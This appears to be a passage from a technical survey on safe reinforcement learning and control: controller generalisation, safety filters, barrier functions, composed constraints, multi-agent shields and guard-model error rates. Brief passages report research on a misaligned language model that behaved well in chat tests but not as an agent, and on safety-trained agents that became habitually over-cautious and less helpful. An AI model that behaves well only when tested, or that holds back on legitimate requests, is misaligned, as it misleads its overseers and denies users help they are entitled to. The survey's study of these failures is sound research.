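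$$\text{Lip}(K) = \sup_{Q_1 \ne Q_2} \frac{\lVert K(Q_1)-K(Q_2)\rVert}{\lVert Q_1-Q_2\rVert}.$$

Suppose this constant is 2 and the nearest training task is 0.1 away from the new one. The right controller for the new task may then differ by up to 0.2 from the one the student learned for that training task. Halving this maximum difference requires training tasks twice as close together, which takes about eight times as many if three numbers describe a task. A mapping with six times the Lipschitz constant would need about $6^3 = 216$ times as many training tasks to keep the same maximum difference.

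This is a worst-case calculation, and a neural network may approximate the mapping correctly between examples. Slutzky and colleagues compare the Lipschitz constants of the two controllers and rely on earlier research that links a high constant to difficulty in learning. They do not directly prove anything about errors on new tasks.

### The theorem

Their main result is

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,(2+4\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert)}\;\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}),$$

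where $\lVert A\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is high if a single direction of the state comes close to being the most persistent, the most responsive to actions and the cheapest to control. The proof needs three assumptions:

- Deviations die out quickly without any control. Precisely, $\lVert A\rVert < 1 - \dfrac{1}{1+(\sqrt2+\sqrt2\,\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert)^{-1}}$.
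- The matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$ are symmetric, and they commute with one another and with $R$. The system then splits into separate one-dimensional systems.
- In at least one of the directions that determine $\alpha$, deviations persist to some extent and disturbances have some effect.

The proof puts an upper limit on how fast the ordinary controller can change as the task changes, and a lower limit on how fast the safe one must. For the ordinary controller, it uses the Riccati equation, whose solution gives $K_{\text{unsafe}}$ and can be found by applying the equation repeatedly to a first guess. Under the first assumption, each application at least halves the distance between any two guesses, so a small change in the task can move the solution only a little. For the safe controller, the proof solves a one-dimensional problem exactly and measures how steeply the solution rises.

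### A worked case in one dimension

Suppose the state $x$ is the tilt of a cup in a robot arm's gripper, with $B = D = R = 1$. A fraction $A$ of the tilt remains at the next step if the arm does nothing. The task is a number $q$ that measures how much tilt matters, from 0 for an empty cup to 1 for a full one.

The first assumption now requires $A$ to be below about 0.26. With $\alpha = 1$, the guaranteed ratio of the two Lipschitz constants is $1/(6A)$. At $A = 0.05$ this is 3.3, so the right safe controller changes at least 3.3 times as fast with the task as the ordinary one. At $A = 0.2$ it is 0.83, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe controller changes faster than the ordinary one.

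However, the one-dimensional problem can be solved exactly, and the true ratio is $1 + 1/A$, which is 21 at $A = 0.05$ and 6 at $A = 0.2$. The theorem's bound is loose, mainly because it overestimates how fast the ordinary controller can change. The next table gives the exact corrections for $A = 0.2$, as a percentage of the current tilt.

| Importance of tilt, $q$ | Ordinary controller | Safe controller |
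|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.08 | 1.5% | 10% |
| 0.16 | 2.8% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% |

Since 80% of any tilt disappears on its own, the ordinary controller gains little by acting. The safe controller must also guard against a steady push in one direction, whose effects accumulate. A push of 1 degree per step would eventually tilt an uncorrected cup by 1.25 degrees. The safe controller's correction therefore rises from zero at $q=0$ to the whole remaining tilt at $q = 0.16$, and stays at that level for larger $q$.

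A small enough $A$ makes the ratio as large as one likes, mostly because the ordinary controller then hardly changes. As $A$ falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the safe controller's steepest slope falls from 1.25 to 1.05, while the ordinary controller's falls from 0.21 to 0.05. A huge ratio therefore doesn't mean that the safe controller is especially hard to learn.

The Lipschitz constant also describes only the steepest part of a mapping. Above $q = 0.16$ the safe controller is constant, which makes it easier to learn there than the ordinary one. Although the best safe behaviour in this example can change quickly with the task, a student could ignore the task and always cancel the whole tilt. At $q = 0.08$, this slightly over-cautious behaviour would raise the worst-case penalty by only 8%, from 0.111 to 0.12 per unit of disturbance.

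Higher-dimensional systems may have no such shortcut. Slutzky and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants numerically in systems with four and eight state variables, including random ones that broke the theorem's assumptions. The safe controller's constant was consistently higher.

### Three experiments

In each experiment, one student network imitated a safe teacher and another imitated a teacher that ignored safety. In the first two experiments, the error is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, divided by the squared size of the teacher's output and multiplied by 10,000. In the third, it is the percentage of the student's actions that did not exactly match the teacher's.

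| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, exact controllers given | Safe | 1.2 | 1,266 |
| | Ordinary | 13 | 14 |
| Linear control, sampled actions given | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Ordinary | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids zones | 0.6 | 145 |
| | Safe, handles wind | 0.7 | 194 |
| | Ordinary | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
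| | Ordinary | 15.8% | 16.9% |

The linear systems had ten state variables and random matrices, with $\lVert A\rVert = 0.5$, which is outside the theorem's assumptions. In the first version, the students were trained on the exact controllers for 64,000 tasks and then predicted the controllers for another 16,000. The safe student fitted its training tasks more closely than the ordinary student did, yet its error on new tasks was about 90 times as large. The safe student's error of 1,266 means its predicted controller was typically off by about 36% of its proper size, compared with less than 4% for the ordinary student's error of 14. In the second version, the students were trained on only 800 tasks, using the teacher's actions in sampled states instead of the whole controller. Both did worse on new tasks, but the safe student did far worse.

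In the second experiment, a simulated quadcopter had two seconds to fly to a target position. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, which were in the same places for every target. The other trained against an adversary that could push the quadcopter with a force of up to 20% of its weight. The students learned from flights to 30 targets and were tested on 10 others. On new flights to the familiar targets, every student's errors were tiny. On the new targets, the students that copied safe teachers made errors six to eight times as large as those of the student that copied the ordinary teacher.

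Part of this difference may come from how long the teachers were trained. The teachers were also neural networks, and the safe ones trained for up to 1,000 rounds, while the ordinary one trained for 200. Longer training can make a network's output vary more sharply between targets, even without any safety requirement.

The third experiment used the office agent and its 24 training and 6 test templates. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with or without the seven safety rules in its prompt. The student was a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. Each template had nine versions with different customer data, some of it deliberately invalid. The researchers kept two versions of each training template for testing, so they also measured errors on training tasks with data the student hadn't seen. New templates raised the safe student's error by 9.5 percentage points and the ordinary student's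 by 1.2.

### Distance from the teacher is not an accident rate

These errors measure how far a student departs from its teacher, which may or may not be dangerous. A quadcopter that passes a forbidden cube at twice the teacher's distance is safe but has a large error, while one that clips a corner may have a small error. Slutzky and colleagues chose this measure because safety requirements change how much reward an agent can earn, which makes rewards hard to compare. But the results don't show how many more collisions the safe student would have on a new target, or whether it would have more than a student of the ordinary teacher.

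The problem is worst for the office agent because its warnings are free text, so a timely warning in different words counts as an error. The safe teacher's demonstrations contain 2,673 actions and the ordinary teacher's 2,349. If the extra actions are all warnings, they make up about 12% of what the safe student had to reproduce. Rewording alone could then account for the whole 9-point gap between the students on new tasks. The researchers had programs that checked whether an agent followed the seven rules, but the student's reported error is based only on exact matches.

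The student was also very small by current standards and, unlike the teacher, never saw the rules. The result is therefore about a small model inferring rules from examples, which is only one way to make a language model safe. A larger model might already know that an email address ending in ".test" is fake.

All three experiments used imitation, so their results may not carry over to constrained training. An imitating student must reproduce the particular safe behaviour its teacher chose, but an agent trained on rewards and costs can learn any behaviour that is safe enough. That includes behaviour that varies less from task to task, as with the arm that always cancels the tilt. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to the optimal safe controller.

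Even with these reservations, the linear experiment is strong evidence for the narrower claim that students can perform almost perfectly on training tasks and still make large errors on new ones. This happened even though the students had plenty of data and no ambiguity about wording. A developer who tests an agent's safety only on training tasks could easily miss such a failure.

### Can a filter avoid the hard part?

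The quadcopter experiment by Slutzky and colleagues suggests how a filter could help, though they did not test one. The forbidden cubes are in the same places for every target, so a filter that checks whether a movement leads into a cube needs no information about the target. By the separation theorem, an exact filter would protect any student on any target. An engineer could therefore use the filter to keep the quadcopter out of the cubes and train the student on the ordinary teacher, which the student imitates better on new targets. The student would then not have to learn how the safe route depends on the target.

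However, the quadcopter might not reach the target. A student of the ordinary teacher flies toward the target as if the cubes weren't there, so the filter may just hold it in front of a cube. A filter can keep the agent safe even if the agent hasn't learned the hard mapping, but the agent may still need to learn that mapping to finish the task safely.

The theorem supports this argument less than the quadcopter experiment does. The theorem's safe controller protects the current task's reward against disturbances, and that reward contains $Q$. A filter that doesn't receive $Q$ can't distinguish which deviations matter, so it can't provide this kind of safety.

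*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) provides some evidence that knowledge about hazards carries over between tasks. Its method trains a safety model to predict how many steps an agent is from an unsafe state, and gives the prediction to the policy as an extra input. The researchers trained the safety model and a policy on one simulated navigation task, then moved both to another, where the policy kept learning but the safety model stayed fixed. This worked significantly better than moving a policy without a safety model. However, the safety model couldn't block the policy's actions, and the policy had time to practise the new task.

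The main objection to the argument is that safety rules may also depend on the task, as they did for the sweeping robot arm of Agrawal and colleagues. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training general-purpose robot policies, also treats the safety of a movement as dependent on the instruction. The filter must then learn a mapping from tasks to rules, and this mapping can also change abruptly, as when the instruction changes from "cut the bread" to "put the knife away".

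Still, the filter's mapping may be much simpler than the policy's. For the knife, the filter only has to infer from the instruction whether the blade may touch the bread and can calculate the rest from the positions of the arm and the bread, while the policy has to derive a whole movement. The argument for filters therefore depends on whether the rule is easier to infer from a new task than the safe behaviour is. The rule is not always easy to infer, since the language-conditioned filter for robot arms hardly distinguished named from unnamed objects when the objects were new.

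Researchers could use the quadcopter to compare a separate filter with learned safety directly. They could add a filter to the student trained by the ordinary teacher, fly it and the safe student to the same new targets, and count collisions and arrivals. They could then make the forbidden cubes depend on the target and repeat the test with a filter that has to learn which cubes are forbidden for each target.

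### Independent evidence

Other recent studies have mostly changed something other than the task. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight constrained-training algorithms that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Each policy trained on one patient and then treated others, for a week at a time instead of a day. With seven algorithms, the share of time that blood glucose stayed in the target range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. With Constrained Policy Optimization, for example, it fell from 87% to 77%. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time even for its training patients.

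In this study, the task was the same for every patient and only the patient's body changed. It therefore tests safety in new environments, though Slutzky and colleagues cite it as evidence that safety fails to generalise across tasks. Time in range also measures skill and safety together, so the study can't show that one carried over and the other didn't.

Kwon and colleagues show that a filter can help in a new environment. They added a predictive filter that forecasts the patient's glucose after each candidate action and makes dangerous actions less likely. This raised time in range by up to 14 points. A simpler filter with fixed rules often made glucose control worse. It corrected high glucose so aggressively that the level fell too low, then recommended food, which kept glucose swinging up and down.

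The predictive filter had an advantage over the policies because its forecasting model used each patient's recent data to adjust to that patient. Some of the gain may come from this information rather than from separating the filter from the policy. The filter's guarantee also depends on the forecast. If the model overestimates glucose by no more than a stated margin with 95% probability, an action the filter permits avoids low glucose over the forecast period with at least 95% probability. However, the designer doesn't know whether the model is that accurate for a new patient.

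Skill and safety diverge more clearly when the safety budget changes. In *CORMA*, the version of the Constrained Decision Transformer that broke its limits under new combinations of budgets still earned high rewards. *GAS* (2026) found that the original version also broke tight limits when only one budget changed, and was too cautious under loose ones. The newer methods in both papers did much better. *CORMA*'s method stayed within every limit on three tasks where all the alternatives broke at least one. So at least some of these failures come from the training method rather than anything inherent in safety. However, a new task can change much more than a new budget, which changes only a few numbers.

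*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned language model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Moving from chat to agentic tasks changes the setting as well as the task. Other experiments have had the opposite result. In one, Anthropic trained its model on chats about ethical dilemmas, which made it safer as an agent.

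*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* provides the most direct evidence that learned safety can transfer. The study trained models on half of a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools and scored them only on the other half, using three random splits. The language model that graded the results was different from the one that supplied the training scores. Most of the requests were legitimate but risky, such as raising a patient's medication without stating the dose, or freeing disk space without saying which files matter. Preference training on safety made the models much safer on the unseen tasks.

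Although safety transferred, the safer models were consistently less helpful across all the training methods. The training data included behaviour that was both safe and helpful, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options, but the models did not learn it, even when the training rewarded both qualities. Before the training, they had typically acted at the first opportunity. They plausibly learned a general habit of holding back, which suits almost any risky request, rather than what each task required. Such a habit would carry over easily because, like the arm's rule of always cancelling the tilt, it hardly depends on the task.

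## Theory: which guarantees survive when constraints, skills and agents are combined

Almost every guarantee described so far covers one safety rule, one task at a time and one agent. A robot arm in a kitchen may have to obey several rules, carry out several skills in a row and share the counter with another arm. The proofs for each rule, skill and arm can then be combined into a proof for the whole system only under extra conditions.

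### Two rules that a robot cannot both keep

A robot stands 3 m along a corridor. It must stay at least 1 m from the wall at 0 m, and at least 1 m from a cart that starts at 6 m and rolls towards the robot at 0.5 m/s. The robot can keep clear of the wall by standing still, and if there were no wall, it could keep clear of the cart by backing away at 0.5 m/s forever. When both rules apply, the space the robot is allowed to occupy shrinks as the cart approaches.

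| Time | Position of the cart | Positions that satisfy both rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6 m | 1 to 5 m |
| 4 s | 4 m | 1 to 3 m |
| 7 s | 2.5 m | 1 to 1.5 m |
| 8 s | 2 m | exactly 1 m |
| 9 s | 1.5 m | none |

At the start, the robot is inside the maximal safe set of each rule, with 2 m to spare on both sides. But it isn't in the maximal safe set for both rules together, because after 8 seconds it can't avoid breaking one of them.

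Now suppose the corridor has an alcove at 4 m, and the robot's top speed is 1 m/s. The robot can escape by driving towards the cart and turning into the alcove, but the cart comes within 1 m of the alcove after 2 seconds, so the robot has to set off within 1 second. Separate filters for the wall and the cart would both let it wait longer, because it could still obey either rule alone. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem. Specialists use the term "leaky corner" for the states that are in every separate safe set but not in the joint safe set. An agent in a leaky corner has not yet broken a rule but inevitably will. Nobody knows how to find these corners in general without repeating the whole reachability calculation with all the rules included.

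Control barrier functions run into the same conflict. Let $x$ be the robot's position, $v$ its velocity towards the cart and $k$ the gain. The barrier conditions for the wall and the cart then require

$$-k(x-1)\ \le\ v\ \le\ k(5-0.5t-x)-0.5.$$

A suitable $v$ exists only if the left side is no larger than the right, which means

$$k(4-0.5t)\ \ge\ 0.5.$$

The position $x$ no longer appears, so the robot can't postpone the conflict by moving along the corridor. With a gain of 1, the two conditions become incompatible after 7 seconds, when there is still half a metre of room. From then on the filter's quadratic program is *infeasible*, meaning it has no solution, so the filter has no action to output.

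*Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (Molnar and Ames, 2023) gives an exact feasibility test for any number of constraints. The test uses every weighted sum of the constraints, with weights of zero or more, in which the effects of the motors cancel. The program is feasible if and only if the remainder of every such sum is at least zero. In the corridor, equal weights cancel the velocity, and the test gives the inequality above.

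Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025) prove in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* that a fixed lower limit and a fixed upper limit on the same quantity are always compatible if the upper limit is above the lower one. Their result covers several quantities at once if the robot can control each independently. A parked cart would meet these conditions because the room between the limits would stay at 4 m, but the moving cart eventually pushes the upper limit below the lower one. The proof also ignores limits on the motors, so a real robot may be too weak to carry out an action that satisfies all the constraints. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) notes that the robot may leave the safe set when no available action satisfies them all.

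### One barrier function for several rules

Designers can also combine the rules into a single function. If the robot must obey rule 1 AND rule 2, the combined function is the smaller of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is positive only when both are. If obeying either rule is enough (OR), the combined function is the larger of the two. For example, a robot avoiding a rectangular table is safe if it is to the left of the table, to the right, in front or behind.

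The smaller of two functions has a kink where they cross, which can make the robot's commands jump. Molnar and Ames therefore use a smooth approximation. For AND it is

$$h = -\frac1\kappa \ln\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\kappa h_i}\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of rules and a larger $\kappa$ gives a sharper corner. This $h$ is never above the true minimum and at most $(\ln N)/\kappa$ below it. With two rules, distances in metres and $\kappa = 10$, the error is at most 7 cm, always on the cautious side. The smooth version of OR errs on the dangerous side, so the designer subtracts $(\ln N)/\kappa$ to be sure. Rules can be nested to any depth in this way.

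The combined $h$ is only a candidate barrier function until someone has checked that its condition can be met in every state. The check fails in the corridor. Midway between the two limits, moving either way brings the robot closer to one of them, so its velocity has no immediate effect on $h$, which keeps falling as the cart approaches. With $\kappa=10$ and a gain of 1, the combined condition becomes impossible to meet there after about 6.7 seconds, slightly earlier than the two separate conditions. An OR can help if it describes a real alternative, such as "1 m from the cart OR inside the alcove", but the robot still has to set off in time.

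### What slack does to the guarantee

The usual remedy for an infeasible program is a *slack variable* $\delta$, which lets the filter relax a constraint at a price:

$$\min_{v,\,\delta}\ \tfrac12\,(v-v_{\text{proposed}})^2 + \tfrac12\, p\,\delta^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h \ge -k h - \delta.$$

The program now always has a solution, but the solution may not be safe. Suppose the designer keeps the wall rule strict and gives slack to the cart rule. The robot backs up to 1 m and stops there, and after 10 seconds the cart hits it, even though the filter computed a valid solution in every cycle up to the collision.

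The remaining guarantee depends on how large the slack can get. If the slack never exceeds $\delta_{\max}$, a robot that starts safe keeps $h \ge -\delta_{\max}/k$. With a gain of $k = 2$ and slack of at most 0.2 m/s, the robot may intrude on its safety margin by up to 10 cm. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) redefines a safe controller as one that keeps the softened constraints within their permitted slack. This guarantee is useful if someone has proved a limit on the slack, but in the corridor nobody could prove one before the collision.

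Slack can also weaken a rule when no constraints conflict. *Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) points out that adding slack to the objective can shift the best solution to one with non-zero slack. The robot from earlier proposes 1.5 m/s towards a wall when its barrier function allows 0.8 m/s. With a penalty weight of $p=1$, the program above picks 1.15 m/s, because allowing a small violation gives a lower total penalty than correcting the speed all the way to 0.8 m/s. With $p=100$, it picks about 0.81 m/s. A designer can avoid this by first computing the smallest slack that makes the constraints compatible, and only then optimising for the task.

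Priorities determine which constraint is relaxed. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025) keeps the constraint that protects a person's head strict and adds slack to the one that protects the hand. With a large penalty on the slack, the robot protects the hand as far as it can, but with a small one it may violate the hand constraint just to follow its planned motion better. The original design, in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), relaxed only the performance goal and kept the safety constraint strict. *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024) multiplies the slack by $h$, so the slack has no effect on the boundary of the safe set. This preserves the guarantee, provided the motors have some influence over $h$ wherever the unrelaxed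 condition might fail on the boundary.

The office agent has fewer such conflicts. Rules that only forbid actions are always compatible for it, because it can satisfy all of them by doing nothing. Conflicts can arise when a rule requires an action. Suppose one rule requires the agent to email a customer about a data leak within an hour, and another forbids it to email customers without a manager's approval. If the manager is away for that hour, the agent can't satisfy both rules, as in the cart example.

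### Skills in sequence

Safety guarantees for successive skills combine only if each skill is safe to start from every state in which the previous one can end. Suppose someone has proved that a robot arm can pick up a cup of water safely, and that it can carry the cup past a laptop safely if it starts at less than 0.2 m/s. If the first skill ends with the arm moving at 0.5 m/s, the arm may spill water on the laptop even though both proofs are correct.

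A single filter that runs throughout meets this condition automatically, because its safe set stays the same whatever the arm is doing. The condition can fail when the rule changes with the task. An arm that has just cut bread may still have the blade in the loaf when the user asks it to put the knife away. If the new rule forbids contact with bread, the arm starts the second task inside the failure set, and no filter can prevent that violation.

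Neary and Samyal (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, apply the chaining condition to learned skills. Each skill has entry conditions, exit conditions and a minimum probability of reaching the exit from the entry. They prove that if every learned skill meets its own specification, the whole system meets the specification for the overall task. For a simple chain of $n$ skills, the guaranteed probability is the product

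$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

For an agent to have a 95% chance of safely finishing a task made up of three skills, each skill needs a success probability of about 98.3%. With ten skills, each needs about 99.5%. Each figure has to hold however the previous skill reached the entry conditions, so the calculation doesn't assume that failures are independent. If one of the three skills reaches only 97% after training, the method recalculates the targets and the other two must reach 99%.

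The weak point is verifying the individual skills. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021) tested the approach in a simulated labyrinth where each action had a 10% chance of having the effect of a different action. It estimated each skill's success rate from 300 runs with randomly chosen starting states. Even 300 successes out of 300 show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above 99%, and a sequence of ten skills with 99% success rates is guaranteed to succeed only about 90% of the time. Random starts can also miss a rare state from which the skill usually fails, and the previous skill may end in that state.

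### New tasks made of familiar subgoals

Chaining could carry learned safety over to unseen tasks by breaking each new task into steps that the policy already knows. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık et al., 2025) does this for instructions in temporal logic. An instruction such as "don't touch green until you have reached blue" becomes an automaton, and software reads off the next subgoal, which consists of something to reach and a list of things to avoid. A single learned policy pursues that subgoal. Its training treats the things to avoid as a hard constraint, using a learned estimate of the worst future violation. If the agent can't reach a subgoal within a time limit, the software tries another.

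Much of what is new in a task never reaches the policy. The policy doesn't receive the rest of the instruction, so a long task gives it no unfamiliar input. The software also relabels the sensor readings from blue and green to "goal" and "forbidden".

On 16 finite tasks that the policy had not trained on, in a grid world and a simulated robot environment, the agent succeeded in 93 to 100% of runs and broke the instruction in at most 2%. It also handled chains of up to 12 subgoals, while a policy trained on short sequences got worse as the chains got longer. On three endless tasks in the robot environment, with episodes ten times as long as in training, it broke the safety rule in 3 to 7% of runs, compared with 13 to 40% for two older methods.

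This is some of the best evidence that learned safety can carry over to new instructions, but it comes without a proof. It also depends on software that correctly recognises every zone and on instructions already translated into logic. Because the method picks one subgoal at a time, it doesn't check that each subgoal ends where the next can safely begin. If the instruction is "go to a blue zone, then to a green one without touching red", the agent may pick a blue zone surrounded by red and be unable to leave. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy approach can miss a solution.

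### Layered controllers

Skills can also be stacked. In many drones, an upper controller decides how far the drone should tilt and a lower one works the rotors to produce that tilt. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, train the upper policy on a simplified model in which every commanded tilt happens at once. If the policy is safe there with probability at least $1-\delta$, then on the full drone it stays safe for the whole run with probability at least

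$$1-\delta-\frac{L\,(e_0+\beta D)}{1-\alpha}.$$

The last term accounts for imperfect tracking. $e_0$ is the initial error in the tilt, $\alpha$ is the fraction of the error that remains after each step, $\beta$ is how much a change of command adds to the error, and $D$ is the limit on the total change in commands over the run. $L$ measures how strongly an error in tilt affects where the drone goes next.

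The proof adds up the differences between the two models at each step, so the guarantee can weaken over longer tasks. With $\delta=0.025$, $L=0.5$, $e_0=0$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the guarantee is 87.5% if the commanded tilt changes by 1 radian in total, and 47.5% if it changes by 5 radians. At 10 radians the theorem gives no guarantee, although the drone may still fly well.

In the simulated test, a drone had to reach a point on the edge of its permitted area. Rabiei and colleagues tried many settings of the lower controller, with 100 starting states each, and the drone left the area only with slow, poorly damped settings. This fits the theorem qualitatively. However, the theorem limits the expected total number of unsafe steps to $\delta$. The training applied that limit to a discounted cost divided by episode length, which is a much looser constraint. The experiment also had only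 one goal. On a new task, someone would first have to establish that the policy is safe in the simplified model.

### Several agents

If every two robots must keep a minimum distance, $n$ robots have

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

constraints, because each new robot adds one for every robot already there. Two robots have one constraint, ten have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. A computer can check thousands of distances quickly. The harder problem is that pairs interact, as the wall and the cart do, so a proof for every pair isn't a proof for the group. Ten robots can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and Choi and colleagues consider it intractable to analyse every possible combination.

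Collision-avoidance systems for aircraft get around this by assuming that no conflict involves more than two vehicles, and air traffic planning normally keeps that assumption true. Choi and colleagues train a policy to do part of this planning by staying out of situations where several drones get close to one another. A second component then picks the most urgent neighbour, and a filter avoids it. This reduced conflicts considerably in tests with small drones and simulated air taxis. The filter's proof still covers only one pair at a time, so safety among more than two vehicles depends on how well the policy has learned to avoid crowds.

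*Assume-guarantee* reasoning can prove that a whole group of agents is safe. Each agent gets its own shield, which may assume that certain other agents meet their guarantees. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) illustrates this with a line of ten cars. The front car drives freely, and each of the other nine must stay behind the car ahead by less than 200 m. Without assumptions, no shield exists for a middle car, because the car behind might ram it and leave it unable to keep its distance from the car in front. A shield becomes possible once it may assume that the car behind never rams it, which that car's own shield guarantees.

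The agents' safety guarantees must not depend on each other in a circle. Suppose robot arm A is safe if arm B is, and B is safe if A is. Both statements remain true when the arms collide, because neither is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore order the agents so that each relies only on those earlier in the order. In their car example, the rearmost car comes first and relies on no other car. The cars don't need to communicate while driving.

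Separate shields are much faster to compute than a central one. For three cars and a reduced maximum distance of 50 m, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. At the full 200 m, the central computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours, while a single car's shield took 6.5 seconds and worked for all nine cars. But people still have to find suitable promises, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art.

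Separate shields can also forbid too much. Suppose two robot arms in a kitchen share a sink, and either may reach in but not both at once. Each shield has to keep its arm safe whatever the other arm does, so neither arm may ever use the sink. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this kind of problem with a *contract*, a set of promises, one from each agent. If arm 2 promises to stay out of the sink, arm 1 may reach in.

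The agents' promises may depend on one another in a circle, because the software checks the whole contract at once. It repeatedly removes states in which it can't give each agent a list of allowed actions such that every combination of choices from those lists keeps all the promises. If the starting state remains, the contract is sound. A learning algorithm then tries approved contracts and favours those that earn the team more reward. In three of the six test environments, no set of shields without promises could enforce the chosen rule.

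Like a single shield, a contract keeps the arms safe when they get a new task, provided that every arm runs its shield, but it may block the task if arm 2 now needs the sink. The arms can change contracts only between episodes, and the best safe behaviour is available only if some contract in the library permits it. The method also needs a finite model that is exact for everything the contract covers. The contract doesn't bind people, so the model has to treat a person who reaches into the sink as part of the environment.

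### Average costs add up and errors compound

Statistical guarantees combine differently, because expected costs add. Kushwaha and colleagues write a policy's expected cost as a sum over all states and actions, each weighted by how often the policy reaches that state and takes that action. If three subtasks have expected costs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the whole job has an expected cost of 1.0, even if a high cost in one makes a high cost in the next more likely. But the three figures must come from the actual sequence. Fetching a sponge may have an expected cost of 0.2 from a tidy counter and 0.6 from the counter the previous subtask left behind.

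The probability of at least one error grows with the number of steps. If each of $n$ steps independently goes wrong with probability $p$, it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose a guard model misses 1% of harmful tool calls. In a run with 50 such calls, the chance that it lets at least one through is 39%. Suppose it also blocks 0.5% of harmless calls. In a run with 200 harmless calls, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. A guard that is right on at least 99% of individual calls can therefore be unreliable over a long task and needlessly interrupt most long tasks.

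Independence is doubtful, because a guard that misses one oddly worded call will probably miss the next with the same wording. If a guard misses 1% of calls, its chance of missing at least one in 50 can be anywhere from 1%, if its errors always occur together, to 50%, if they never do. When errors always occur together, a guard that misses one call misses all 50. Two guards that each miss 10% of harmful calls will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same calls, which is quite possible for models trained on similar data.

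### Is there a comparable theorem for learned safety?

Theorems that combine guarantees exist for learned policies. Neary and Samyal cover skills used in sequence, and Rabiei and colleagues cover layers. Both results assume that each learned policy already meets its own safety requirement, whereas constructing a shield proves that the requirement is met in the shield's model. Neither result covers a single network that has to work out how to combine its skills to follow an instruction it has never seen.

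Such a theorem would need a limit on how far the network can stray from safe behaviour on the new task. Suppose that in every state, the probability of any set of actions under the policy differs from its probability under a safe teacher by at most $\eta$. Adding up these differences over $T$ steps, as in the proof for layered controllers, shows that the policy's chance of failure is at most $T\eta$ higher than the teacher's. With $\eta = 0.1\%$ and 200 steps, that bound is 20 percentage points.

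Developers can estimate $\eta$ for familiar tasks by testing. To bound it for an unseen task, they would have to know how fast the right behaviour changes with the instruction and how well the network follows that change. The results of Slutzky and colleagues are discouraging here, because the safe controller in their linear systems changed faster with the task than the ordinary one. A filter needs such a bound only if it infers its rule from the instruction.

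## Controlled experiments: what happens when the filter and the policy disagree

A filter's guarantee holds whatever the policy proposes, but an agent whose filter overrides it at every step may never finish its task. A policy trained behind a filter may also learn less than its designers hoped, which becomes obvious when they remove the filter.

### Action aliasing

The robot's barrier function lets it approach a wall at no more than 0.8 m/s. If the policy proposes 1.0, 1.5 or 3.0 m/s, the robot drives at 0.8 m/s each time, ends up in the same place and earns the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this *action aliasing*. The policy loses information only about the part of the proposal that the filter removes. It can still learn about its speed along the wall, because proposals of 1.5 m/s towards the wall with 0.2 or 0.6 m/s along it have different results.

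Aliasing matters even if the filter stays on permanently. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup of water and would earn the most reward at 0.5 m/s, because it would spill less. A policy that proposes 1.5 m/s would have to lower its proposal by more than 0.7 m/s before the robot slowed down. Learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps, and here a small step has no effect, so the robot keeps driving at 0.8 m/s.

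How this happens depends on where the designer puts the filter in the learning algorithm. Many algorithms train a critic $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward that follows an action, and then shift the policy's actions in the direction in which $Q$ rises. If the designer treats the filter as part of the environment, the critic rates proposed actions. A perfect critic would give 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0 m/s the same rating, which leaves no slope to follow. If the designer treats the filter as part of the policy, the critic rates only executed actions, and the algorithm calculates the effect of a proposal with the chain rule:

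$$\frac{dQ}{da_{\text{proposed}}} = \frac{dQ}{da_{\text{executed}}}\cdot\frac{da_{\text{executed}}}{da_{\text{proposed}}}.$$

The last factor is 1 below the speed limit and 0 above it. Above the limit, the critic may correctly estimate that a slower speed is better, but the algorithm multiplies this estimate by 0.

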